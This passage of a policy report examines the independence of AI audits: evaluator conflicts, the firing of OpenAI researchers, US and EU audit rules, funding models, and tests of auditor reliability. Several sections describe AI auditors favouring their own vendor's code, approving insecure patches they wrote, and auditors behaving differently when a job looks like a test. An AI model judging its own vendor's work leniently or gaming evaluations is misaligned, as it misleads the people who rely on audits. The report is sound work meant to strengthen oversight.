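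Bak-Coleman, a researcher, objects that the word "simultaneously" leaves out people who have just left a company, recently consulted for it or hope to join it. When METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the answer on the checklist was still "No", which was accurate because talks are not employment. METR appears to have disclosed the talks itself, since Bak-Coleman's evidence is a link to METR's disclosures. But a less open organization could have given the same answer without disclosing the talks.

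In another case, someone who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. Academic journals commonly ask about past ties as well as current ones. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as one of its embedded assessors in November, took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has control over Goodfire. Such a tie would give an evaluator a motive to be too harsh rather than too lenient, but readers would still have reason to doubt the result.

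A few days earlier, Bak-Coleman (2026) had made a broader objection in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Wealthy investors in AI companies also give to charities, many linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on AI safety. Those charities fund many of the Forum's twelve members, and staff move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' shareholders funded the groups that inspected those companies.

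Bak-Coleman says that people involved in the Forum responded by pointing to AEF-1, which prompted the December criticism. Bak-Coleman also expected defenders to say that some donors had moved their shares into charitable funds and that former employees had sold theirs. Such steps reduce the financial conflict for those individuals, but the evaluators still depend on a small group of donors, many of whom made or increased their fortunes in the industry.

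None of these connections is evidence that an evaluator softened a finding, and Bak-Coleman's argument is mainly about independence in appearance. Under METR's policy, the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. Many people probably would trust it less because of recent jobs and job talks. The donors' influence is harder to judge, because charities that worry about catastrophic AI risks might prefer evaluators who find serious problems, while investors in AI companies might prefer the opposite.

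Conflicts of interest from employment would be easy to check for by asking auditors about their jobs in the past few years and any pending offers. A rule against money from anyone with a stake in AI would be much harder to follow, because few other donors have been willing to fund this work.

### Employees who talk to the auditor

An auditor also relies on what the vendor's employees are willing to say. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and needed them to explain how OpenAI had assembled its datasets. Employees can also warn an auditor that something is missing from the supplied records, which no search of those records would reveal.

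On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

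The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he heard that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

If OpenAI's account is right, it enforced the kind of rule that outside audits depend on, because a company will not open its files to auditors if it cannot control what other information gets out. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI punished an employee over contact with an evaluator it had invited in. Other employees may not know which account to believe, and the safest course for them is to tell METR less.

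The Forum's letter asks companies to let staff speak candidly with evaluators, but it demands protection from retaliation only for the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose protected channels for employees who report wrongdoing, though as part of the highest assurance levels, which no auditor could yet provide when they wrote.

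## Who appoints and pays the auditor now, and who else could?

METR could investigate only because OpenAI gave it access. New rules in America and Europe will make outside audits of AI companies more common, but nearly all of these rules still let the company choose and pay its auditor.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration now uses for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026): the company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports.

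The accord has no legal force. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, while Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some in early December. Each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

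The accord also does not define "independent". Avani Desai, chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, objects that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. A firm might help design a company's controls and then audit them, or accept a scope that leaves out the main risks (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). The accord itself shows the gap she describes, though Schellman sells audits of this kind and would gain from a stricter definition. It also certified Anthropic's management of AI in January 2025.

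A vendor's AI could do much of the work in the first two layers. The third requires an outsider, but an outside firm that used the vendor's model for everything would qualify. The accord also doesn't bar one signatory from auditing another, so Google could audit Anthropic, in which it owns a stake.

### Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies that train the largest models and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They need an audit every year from 1 January 2028.

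The company chooses the auditor and pays it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of such models, and a lead auditor signs the report. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

These rules would keep Google from auditing Anthropic. They may not keep out an audit firm that also sells the company consulting, because the act does not define "financial interest." If the term means shares and loans, as it usually does in accounting, the act would have allowed Andersen's arrangement with Enron. The act also sets no limit on how many years a firm can audit the same company, and nobody repeats a sample of the firm's work.

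The auditor mainly reports on whether the company has written, published and followed a safety framework. Since the company writes the framework, it sets much of the standard for its own audit.

The company may also require the auditor to work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor with a million pages of logs to read would then probably have to use the company's computers and perhaps its AI, which the act permits. The report must describe the audit's methodology, so a reader might at least learn which model the auditor used.

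Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Lawmakers amended the bill to clarify the auditor's qualifications, partly in response to concerns from Anthropic, and to make clear that private citizens cannot sue under it (Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*).

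An audit law can also have little effect because few companies think it applies to them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, whose scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from 18.

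### Where European law accepts self-assessment

The European Union's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act let vendors assess many products themselves. For others, the vendor must choose and pay a notified body, an organisation that a member state has approved to check products. A notified body must not help design the products it assesses or sell consulting that would compromise its judgement. The Cyber Resilience Act also forbids it to tie its assessors' pay to the results of their assessments.

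| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| AI for hiring, credit scoring and most other high-risk uses | The vendor |
| AI that identifies people from their faces or bodies | The vendor, if it follows approved standards in full; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on those products requires, often a notified body |
| Most ordinary software and connected devices | The vendor |
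| Browsers, password managers and operating systems | The vendor, if it follows approved standards in full; otherwise a notified body |
| Firewalls and intrusion-detection systems | An outside body |

The last three rows come from the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties begin in December 2027. The Act mostly excludes services that run only on the seller's servers.

A vendor that assesses its own product can test it with its own AI, as long as the vendor takes legal responsibility for the declaration that the product complies. Neither act restricts whose AI a notified body may use.

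Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate those models themselves. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, also requires independent outside evaluators, but it excuses developers that search for qualified ones and find none. The European Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate a model, and the developer has no say in who they are.

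### Accountants, certifiers and the person who signs

A company chooses the accounting firm that writes its SOC 2 report. The profession's code bars the firm from owning shares in the client, charging a fee that depends on the result or making the client's management decisions. The firm can still sell the client some other services. A vendor's AI cannot sign the opinion, but the firm can use AI to collect and test evidence.

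Certification of AI management works similarly. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. It builds on general rules that bar a certifier from advising a client on the management system it certifies and require someone outside the audit team to decide whether to grant the certificate. The certificate covers how a company manages AI, not any particular model.

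Financial audit regulators have thought most about what happens when AI does an auditor's work. In Britain, the lead auditor signs the opinion on a company's accounts by name. In 2025, the country's Financial Reporting Council reviewed how the six largest audit firms used automated tools, including AI, and found that the firms did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality.

In America the audit firm signs the audit report and names the lead partner in a separate filing. In 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron, asked firms about generative AI. The firms said that whoever uses a tool remains responsible for the result and that supervisors should review the work as closely as any other work.

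Both systems hold the signatory accountable, which gives her a strong reason to be careful, but she can only vouch for what she can check. METR's investigators could not read everything that OpenAI's model wrote for them, and a legal duty to sign would not have given them more time to do so.

### What Congress is considering

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). It would allow only licensed "independent verification organizations" to audit AI developers. These auditors would also judge whether a company's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. That judgement would be far more useful than a compliance check, but it would also give a friendly auditor much more room to be lenient.

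Parts of the draft became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its duties, including independent audits, varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer ones. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases a model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. As of early December, none had become law. None would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its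 audits.

### A fund that assigns auditors

A levy on AI companies could pay for a fund like Gujarat's, which assigned auditors at random and got far more truthful reports. The fund would gain nothing from a lenient report, and auditors would have no client to please. Auditors would earn more for accurate reports only if the fund checked some of their work and paid for accuracy, as Gujarat's did.

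The cost would be small for the largest companies. Auditing the accord's six signatories every year would cost the fund $6 million at $1 million each, the lowest price Brundage and colleagues give for a level 2 audit. If the fund also repeated a fifth of the work and spent $600,000 on administration, it would need $7.8 million a year. Even if each of the six companies had revenue of only $500 million, they would pay just 0.26% of their revenue.

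The United States nearly tried this for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted for Senator Al Franken's plan for a board, made up mostly of investors, to choose the agency that first rated each new package of loans. The issuer would pay that agency and could buy more ratings elsewhere. The final law required the SEC to study the idea and then, if it thought a rule was needed, to adopt this plan or a better one. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the next year, but it never set up a system. Opponents had argued that agencies with guaranteed work would compete less on quality, and that investors might mistake the board's choice of an agency for official approval of the rating.

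England's experience with local councils shows another way that assigning auditors can go wrong. Public Sector Audit Appointments, a non-profit company, chooses an auditor for each council that opts in, as nearly all do, and sets the fees. By the deadline for the 2022–23 accounts, auditors had finished 5 of 467 audits. Late accounts and tougher regulation contributed to the backlog, but so did a shortage of auditors willing to do the work at the going rate. Under the next contracts, fees rose by about 150%. A fund for AI audits would face the same problem if its fees were too low to compete with AI companies for experts. The companies that paid the levy would also have an incentive to lobby to keep it low.

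### A regulator

A regulator can send its own staff, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, or supervise testers that a company hires, as the Bank of England does in CBEST. Officials have a reason to want an accurate report mainly because they take the blame if a disaster follows a clean one. They get little credit for passing a sound product quickly, so they may be too strict. Either taxpayers pay for the audits or the companies do through fees.

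Regulators also struggle to hire enough experts. The FAA had only a few dozen people overseeing Boeing's representatives, and AI companies pay far more than governments do. An understaffed regulator will be tempted to let the vendor's AI do the examining and to review only the summary.

Fees can make even a regulator dependent on the companies it oversees. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, was funded by fees from those banks, and a bank could move to another regulator by changing its charter. The Senate inquiry into the financial crisis found that one bank, Washington Mutual, provided 12–15% of the office's revenue. Examiners reported serious problems there for years, but the office rarely forced the bank to fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress voted to abolish the office two years later. An AI regulator funded by fees from half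 a dozen companies would depend on each of them at least as much, although they could not switch to a rival regulator unless Congress created one.

### Insurers

An insurer loses money when it trusts a bad audit, so it has a more direct interest in accuracy than any other payer. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sold insurance together with regular inspections of its customers' boilers. In the 1890s, fire insurers backed the laboratory that became UL, which still tests electrical goods.

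An insurer has reason to pay for an audit if it reduces expected claims by more than it costs. Suppose a customer has a 2% chance each year of a $5 million loss, so the insurer expects to pay $100,000. The $12,480 audit from the earlier example is worth buying if it cuts the risk to 1.7%, which saves $15,000, but not if it cuts it only to 1.8%, which saves $10,000. The smart-contract data are compatible with either figure and with no benefit at all, so an insurer might reasonably choose a $480 scan instead.

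Many insurers settle for a questionnaire about the customer's security. In 2022, after an attack on an electronics manufacturer, Travelers asked a court to cancel the company's cyber policy because the manufacturer had wrongly stated that it required a second login step throughout its systems. Investigating only the customers that make a claim is cheap for the insurer, but it doesn't protect anyone who relied on a customer's security in the meantime.

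AI also makes it harder for insurers to spread their risks. An insurer with 1,000 of these customers would expect about 20 claims a year, costing $100 million. If 300 of them used the same AI model and attackers exploited one flaw in it, the insurer would owe $1.5 billion at once. Insurers can protect themselves by refusing cover, but then they have no reason to pay anyone to check the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI claims from general liability policies.

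One new scheme combines insurance with formal attestation. The accountants' institute behind SOC 2 has announced a joint offering with AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents. According to Desai, a company gets both a SOC 2 report and certification against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and the technical tests are repeated every quarter. AIUC has a strong incentive to want strict tests if it bears the losses when a certified agent fails. That incentive is weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk, because AIUC also benefits when more companies get certified. The company still chooses and pays the accounting firm, as with any SOC 2 report.

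### Groups of buyers

Buyers want to know about faults before they buy, and they can share the cost of finding out. If a hundred hospitals split a $60,000 audit of a records system, each pays $600. Together they can also require the vendor to give their auditor access as a condition of the sale, which a single hospital rarely has the power to do.

European banks and insurers already audit large cloud providers jointly, including Google and Microsoft, through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group. Financial regulators helped by requiring banks to secure audit rights over important suppliers and by accepting joint audits.

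Hospitals have no such pressure, and each would prefer the others to pay. If the group publishes its report, hospitals that paid nothing can read it. Keeping the report secret recovers more of the group's costs, but then the public learns nothing. Credit rating agencies had the same problem. They sold ratings to investors until around 1970, then began charging issuers, and one common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy to share ratings without paying. Buyers who have already installed a product may also want to keep its faults quiet, since publicity would alert attackers.

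### Bounties

Bug bounties pay only for real flaws, not for fruitless searches, and they may have reduced hacks of smart contracts. But the payer has to sort the good reports from the bad, and AI has made that much more work, as curl's maintainers found.

The vendor usually runs its own bug bounty programme. It decides which products are in scope, whether a flaw counts, what to pay and often whether the hunter may publish. A vendor that wanted few flaws reported could offer low rewards and exclude its weakest product. An insurer can learn little from a programme that produces few reports, because outsiders don't know how many people looked for flaws.

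Some of these problems disappear when someone other than the vendor pays. Since 2005, the Zero Day Initiative, now part of the security company Trend Micro, has paid independent researchers for flaws they find in other companies' products. It reports each flaw to the product's maker and normally publishes the details after 120 days if there is no fix. Trend Micro benefits because it can protect its own customers sooner. This arrangement works best for software that runs on the customer's own machines.

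### Could the threat of a lawsuit do the same job?

If an auditor had to pay for the damage caused by faults it carelessly missed, it might be strict no matter who hired it. The careless audit firm in the earlier example saves $10,980 by cutting corners. Suppose its carelessness adds five percentage points to the chance of a $5 million loss, and the client wins full compensation one time in ten. The firm then expects to pay $25,000, so doing the job properly is cheaper. If the contract caps its liability at the $5,000 fee, it expects to pay only $25, so cutting corners is cheaper.

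A rule against such caps would not be enough, because a small firm may be unable to pay in full. If its assets are worth $200,000, it expects to lose only $1,000 by being careless. Auditors would also need to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check on them.

Third parties who rely on an audit have a weaker claim against the auditor than the client does. In 1931 New York's highest court refused to make accountants liable for ordinary negligence to everyone who might rely on a balance sheet, because the damages could be unlimited. The House of Lords took a similar view for England in 1990. American law makes an exception for investors who buy newly issued securities. They can sue the auditor without proving that it was careless, and the auditor has to show that it investigated properly.

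Heavy liability can also drive the auditor away. In July 2010 Congress exposed credit rating agencies to investor lawsuits over ratings quoted in offer documents. The agencies promptly refused to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required the ratings for many public sales of packaged loans, so those sales stopped until the SEC waived the requirement days later. An auditor of advanced AI facing unlimited liability for a catastrophe would probably refuse to sign too.

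Lawmakers could instead make the vendor pay for harm its software causes. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for some harms that their models cause to others. European countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt rules that make software companies liable for certain injuries and losses even if they were not negligent. Liability gives a vendor a good reason to find and fix faults in its software, but a hospital deciding what to buy would still have no outside report.

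### Keeping the door open to newcomers

Licensing and assignment can shut out some of the people best able to do the work. A small team that is very good at breaking into AI systems may have no accounting licence, long track record or insurance. If the licensing rules require all three, the work will go to large professional firms, which are also the most likely to have other business with the vendors.

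Credit ratings are another cautionary example. In 1975 the SEC began recognising certain agencies, whose ratings then counted under its rules, but it had no formal criteria for newcomers to meet. By 2002 mergers had left only three recognised agencies. Congress opened up the process in 2006, and several more agencies registered, but the same three still issue the great majority of ratings.

A related problem with random assignment is that better auditors get no more work than mediocre ones. A fund could give more assignments to auditors whose results hold up when someone repeats their work. It could also admit newcomers who pass a practical test, and at first use them only as second auditors alongside an established firm.

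Illinois's act, by contrast, requires auditors to demonstrate competence but not to hold a licence, so a new firm can compete as soon as it has hired the right people. But the company being audited decides whether its preferred auditor is competent, at least until the attorney general objects.

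## What evidence would show that independence is being preserved?

Even when a law requires an independent auditor, a hospital or an insurer reading the report still has to judge whether the auditor was independent. Much of what vendors and auditors publish is little help. A long list of clean reports could come from good products or from an auditor who never fails anyone. A written policy on conflicts of interest describes only what an auditor intends to do, and Gujarat's auditors reported false readings despite working under strict rules.

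A vendor's own benchmark scores can mislead even if the vendor is honest. *Self-Attribution Bias* measured how well a model's ratings separated working patches from broken ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The model scored 0.99 when it saw the patches in a new conversation, but 0.89 when it rated a patch in the same response where it wrote the patch. A benchmark made of fixed examples would show only the higher score.

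The number of flaws found means little unless the vendor also discloses how much effort it put into searching. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends disclosing the number of runs, the cost of failed runs, the number of candidate flaws and the number of accepted findings.

### Grading an audit from 0 to 3

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit on who controls the auditor, what technology it shares with the auditee, and who could have altered the records.

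| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technology shared with the auditee | Who could alter the records unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee's own operators, or the AI reviewing itself | Same model and version, instructions, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the AI that wrote them |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation, under the same managers | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or the AI's provider |
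| 2 | A separate firm that the auditee hires and pays | Different vendor, model and tools; at most the same cloud service | A provider that invents records before they enter the log |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared model; the auditor adds fixed-rule checks that others can repeat | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

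If either side refuses to disclose its models and tools, the technology grade cannot exceed 1. A named person must sign the opinion, whatever the grades.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because anyone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to get past only one safeguard. Suppose a regulator appoints the auditor (3), but the auditor uses the auditee's model (0) and relies on the AI's own account of what it did (0). The audit gets 0 overall, whereas an average would give it 1. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared both rules with their model's estimate of how many missed faults an audit would report in the worst case. The average overrated the audit in 92% of the 64 combinations of grades, and the lowest grade did so in 27%.

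They caution that the rule's comparison between scales is partly arbitrary, since a 2 for control need not be worth as much as a 2 for technology. The overall grade also hides large differences. An internal team with other vendors' models and secure records scores 1 for control and 3 on the other two scales, while a regulator's auditor with the same technology but ordinary logs scores 1 for records and 3 on the other two. Both get 1 overall. In the calculations, the internal team reports at least 52% of missed faults of every kind, but the regulator's auditor reports none of those that an operator could erase from the logs. An audit graded 2 on every scale gets a higher overall grade than the internal team but reports only 46% in the worst case.

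Multiplying the grades ranked audits slightly better than taking the lowest one. The comparison also assumes that self-review contributes nothing. If self-reviewers reported 20% of the faults they found, the average would rank audits better than the lowest grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the lowest-grade rule because it is easy to read and shows where an audit is weakest, but they want auditors to publish all three grades.

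The grades describe an arrangement, not how well anyone worked within it. To learn that, a relying party needs tests.

### Planting faults

A tester who works for neither side plants known flaws, called seeded faults, in a copy of the product without the auditor's knowledge, then counts how many appear in the auditor's final report. If the auditor can't tell planted faults from real ones, the test measures both how well it finds faults and whether it reports them.

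If the auditor reports all 60 seeded faults, a relying party can be about 95% confident that its true miss rate is below 5%, because an auditor with a 5% miss rate would find all 60 only 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). Three misses out of 60 would raise that upper limit to about 12%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 seeded faults without a miss.

If an AI misses 20% of the faults in its own vendor's code but only 10% in a rival's, a tester needs about 200 faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 60 in each group, the chance is about one in three.

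The choice of faults matters as much as their number. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), who work for the security company AISLE, used real flaws instead of planted ones in *HoF-Bench*. They chose 95 that AISLE's AI had found in open-source software. Ten inexpensive models each searched the affected files four times, and the best model found 65 of the flaws. When the models also got a short briefing on the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and none found 11 others. Of the 21 easy flaws, 18 were in JavaScript or PHP programs, while nine of the 11 hard ones were in C. A tester who planted only easy faults could make any of these models look excellent.

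Real flaws are more lifelike than flaws planted by a person, which may not resemble the mistakes a model makes in its own code. But collections of real flaws have their own biases. AISLE's collection contains only flaws found by an AI, so it omits any that AI tends to overlook. Once such a collection is public, later models may also have been trained on the answers.

A scanner can avoid missing any flaws by flagging everything, so the tester must also count false flags. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models submitted 334 reports of flaws in the core of Windows. For three models, 79–86% of the reports described a new and genuine flaw, compared with 47–60% for the other four. These figures are not false-flag rates, which would require knowing how much sound code each model examined.

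The US Geological Survey already publishes both missed detections and false alarms for its chemical tests. *Organic Blind Sample Project* shows that one test missed acetaminophen in 1 of 55 samples that contained it and never reported it in the 31 that did not. The same method did worse on the antiviral drug acyclovir, with 7 misses in 35 samples and 16 false alarms in 47, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

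Few software auditors publish anything similar. One exception is Certisyn, which provides tools for verifying records. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, its September 2026 study covered 60 cases with four types of fault, gave a detection rate for each type, and found no false flags on 60 clean cases. By the same arithmetic as above, the false-flag rate is probably below 5%. Outsiders can rerun a sample of the checks with one command. However, Certisyn tested its own instrument, not an AI auditing another AI. No comparable figures from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google are known.

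An auditor can cheat by comparing the test copy with an earlier version of the code, or by searching more thoroughly when the job looks like a test. A vendor that knows where the planted faults are can also tell the auditor. The tester can make cheating harder by planting faults at unpredictable times, removing the code's change history and telling nobody at the vendor where the faults are.

### One program under two names

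In a label-swap test, an AI examines the same program in separate sessions, once labelled as its own vendor's work and once as a rival's. Suppose it examines 400 programs this way and its two verdicts differ on 42, with the more lenient verdict under its vendor's name in 30 cases and under the rival's in 12. Verdicts also vary between runs with the same label, so 42 differences alone would not show bias. But if the label made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

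Labels saying who wrote the code can sway AI auditors. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models identical code and attributed it either to a distinguished security engineer or to a new junior developer. On their measure, the attribution shifted the models' verdicts by 18.4% on average. It changed how readily the models flagged code, but made them no better at telling flawed code from sound code.

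The effect of a vendor's name is less clear. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that older models favoured options matching their own identity in 20 of 24 tests, some of which involved security technologies. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all ten models tested gave higher scores to work labelled "your own selection" than to work labelled as another model's. The average gap was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, but the models were judging ingredients for a story, not code.

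*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) found no consistent preference among newer models for text credited to their own family. On a ten-point scale, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored one text 0.75 points higher when the file name credited Claude instead of a rival, and another text 0.56 points lower. An average near zero can hide large effects on particular documents, so a relying party should ask for the individual results. Popov repeated each combination of text and label 152 times to detect differences of 0.1 points, and the experiment cost about $36.

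Words of praise may affect scores more than names do. In *Structured but Fragile*, calling a poor security plan "optimal" raised its score by 1.68 points on a six-point scale. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, recommend publishing an AI judge's sensitivity to such cues alongside its accuracy, and swapping the order in which it receives two pieces of code.

A test for bias has to run the product the way customers run it. A vendor can pass a label-swap test by hiding the author's name from the model, but the model may still be biased. In one experiment in *Self-Attribution Bias*, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier work, although telling them they had written it made little difference.

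### Repeating audits at random

A relying party can also ask a different firm that uses another vendor's model to repeat a random sample of audits, as the engineering colleges repeated audits in Gujarat. Suppose an auditor withholds a serious fault in one audit out of ten. Ten random repeats have a 65% chance of including at least one of those audits, and thirty have a 96% chance. If the new firm finds only 70% of the withheld faults, its chances of catching the auditor fall to 52% and 89%.

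The firm that repeats an audit must not see the original report. Shahriar and colleagues found that telling a model how an earlier analysis had judged the code shifted its verdicts by 23.5%. Comments in the code can also mislead a model. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which withholding unverifiable comments from an AI reviewer worked better than telling it to distrust them.

An honest audit can miss flaws, so a flaw missing from the original report does not prove leniency. In an experiment by Simecek and colleagues, one run found on average only 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four runs. The difference between the original report and a re-audit is therefore best compared with the difference between two honest runs.

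Having a second firm repeat some audits can fail as a check if the first auditor learns in advance which ones will be repeated, or if the auditee gives the second firm a cleaner version of the code. Two firms that regularly check each other may also agree to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that Congress created after Enron.

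### Estimating the faults that nobody found

When two auditors examine the same product, the overlap between their findings helps estimate how many faults both missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

Suppose Auditor A finds 40 faults, Auditor B finds 30, and 24 faults are on both lists. A found 24 of B's 30 faults, or 80%. If A also found 80% of all the faults, there are 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 in total. Together the auditors found 46, so about four remain undiscovered. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the data needed for this calculation: the number of faults that only A found (16), that only B found (6) and that both found (24), which can't be worked out from two reports that give only totals.

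The method assumes that a fault A has found is no easier for B to find than any other. Shared blind spots break this assumption. If the product has 20 more faults that neither auditor's AI can detect, the true total is 70, but the auditors' lists don't change and the estimate is still 50. In the extreme case, two auditors using the same model find the same 40 faults, and the formula gives an estimate of zero remaining faults.

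The error is also large in practice. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared such estimates with the results of real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were much too low. Auditors can lower the estimate further by sharing notes, which increases the overlap between their findings. A relying party should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum and ask for at least four auditors with different methods.

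Another method tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) estimates users' exposure to unknown faults from the number of faults seen exactly once. If many faults have appeared only once, many more probably remain undiscovered. In simulations with 25 observations, the estimate averaged 29.3%, compared with a true figure of 27.7%, and the average estimate was not too low at any sample size. But the method measures users' accidental exposure to faults, not the risk from attackers who search for rare ones.

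### Logging every run

A buyer who can see a complete log can easily catch a seller who runs twenty scans and shows only the one that came back clean. The log needs to show how many scans were run and, for each one, the version of the code scanned, the model used, and the findings.

Such a log must also be hard to alter. Before each run, the software records a fingerprint of the code, a short string that would change if the code changed at all. Later fingerprints depend on earlier entries, and an outside witness keeps copies of the fingerprints, so rewriting an old entry creates a mismatch. This gives a grade of 2 for records. To reach 3, the AI must run inside secure hardware that signs a statement of exactly which program ran, so the provider can't invent a run.

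*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built to produce such evidence. The auditor and the vendor load the model, the tests and the data into secure hardware, and the system runs the tests and posts signed results to a public registry. Users can then check that they are dealing with the model that was tested, without the vendor revealing the model's inner workings.

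A signed result proves that a run took place, but it doesn't rule out that the vendor rehearsed in private first. Rehearsal is less useful if the relying party chooses the settings after the vendor submits the final version.

A genuine record can also be incomplete. Certisyn excluded 82 of the 3,413 web addresses it monitored because its tool might not have read the whole page. In 74 of those cases, the tool had stopped reading exactly at its size limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record to state whether the examination finished and what it left out.

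Logs are also useful as a record of what a vendor knew. Sistany (2026) argues in *After Cheap Discovery* that the rules that apply to vendors take effect only when an outsider sees someone exploiting a flaw, not when the vendor finds it. A duty to act on internal knowledge would require an independent record of that knowledge.

### Comparing reports with later breaches

If an auditor's reports are informative, products that get clean ones should suffer fewer breaches than similar products that get bad ones. Testing this takes a lot of data because breaches are uncommon. If 4% of products without clean reports were breached, which is the rate of hacks found for smart contracts, and 2% of comparable products with clean reports were, a researcher would need about 1,140 products in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small audit firm could never supply that many, but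 a vendor that scans thousands of products could.

Outsiders can gather some of this evidence from public records. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studies companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's security programme for selected firms, using the international list of published software flaws. It records who found each flaw and how many days passed between reserving an entry on the list and publishing it. Anyone relying on a vendor's self-audits could use the same records to check whether people outside the company find a shrinking share of the serious flaws in its products, as they should if the audits work.

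Such comparisons must account for the type of flaw. Errors in how a program handles memory, which AI is especially good at finding, made up 36.3% of published flaws at the Glasswing firms and 19.8% at the comparison firms. A vendor can also improve its record by fixing flaws without publishing them, and an auditor can improve its own by accepting only low-risk clients.

### Publishing fees and dismissals

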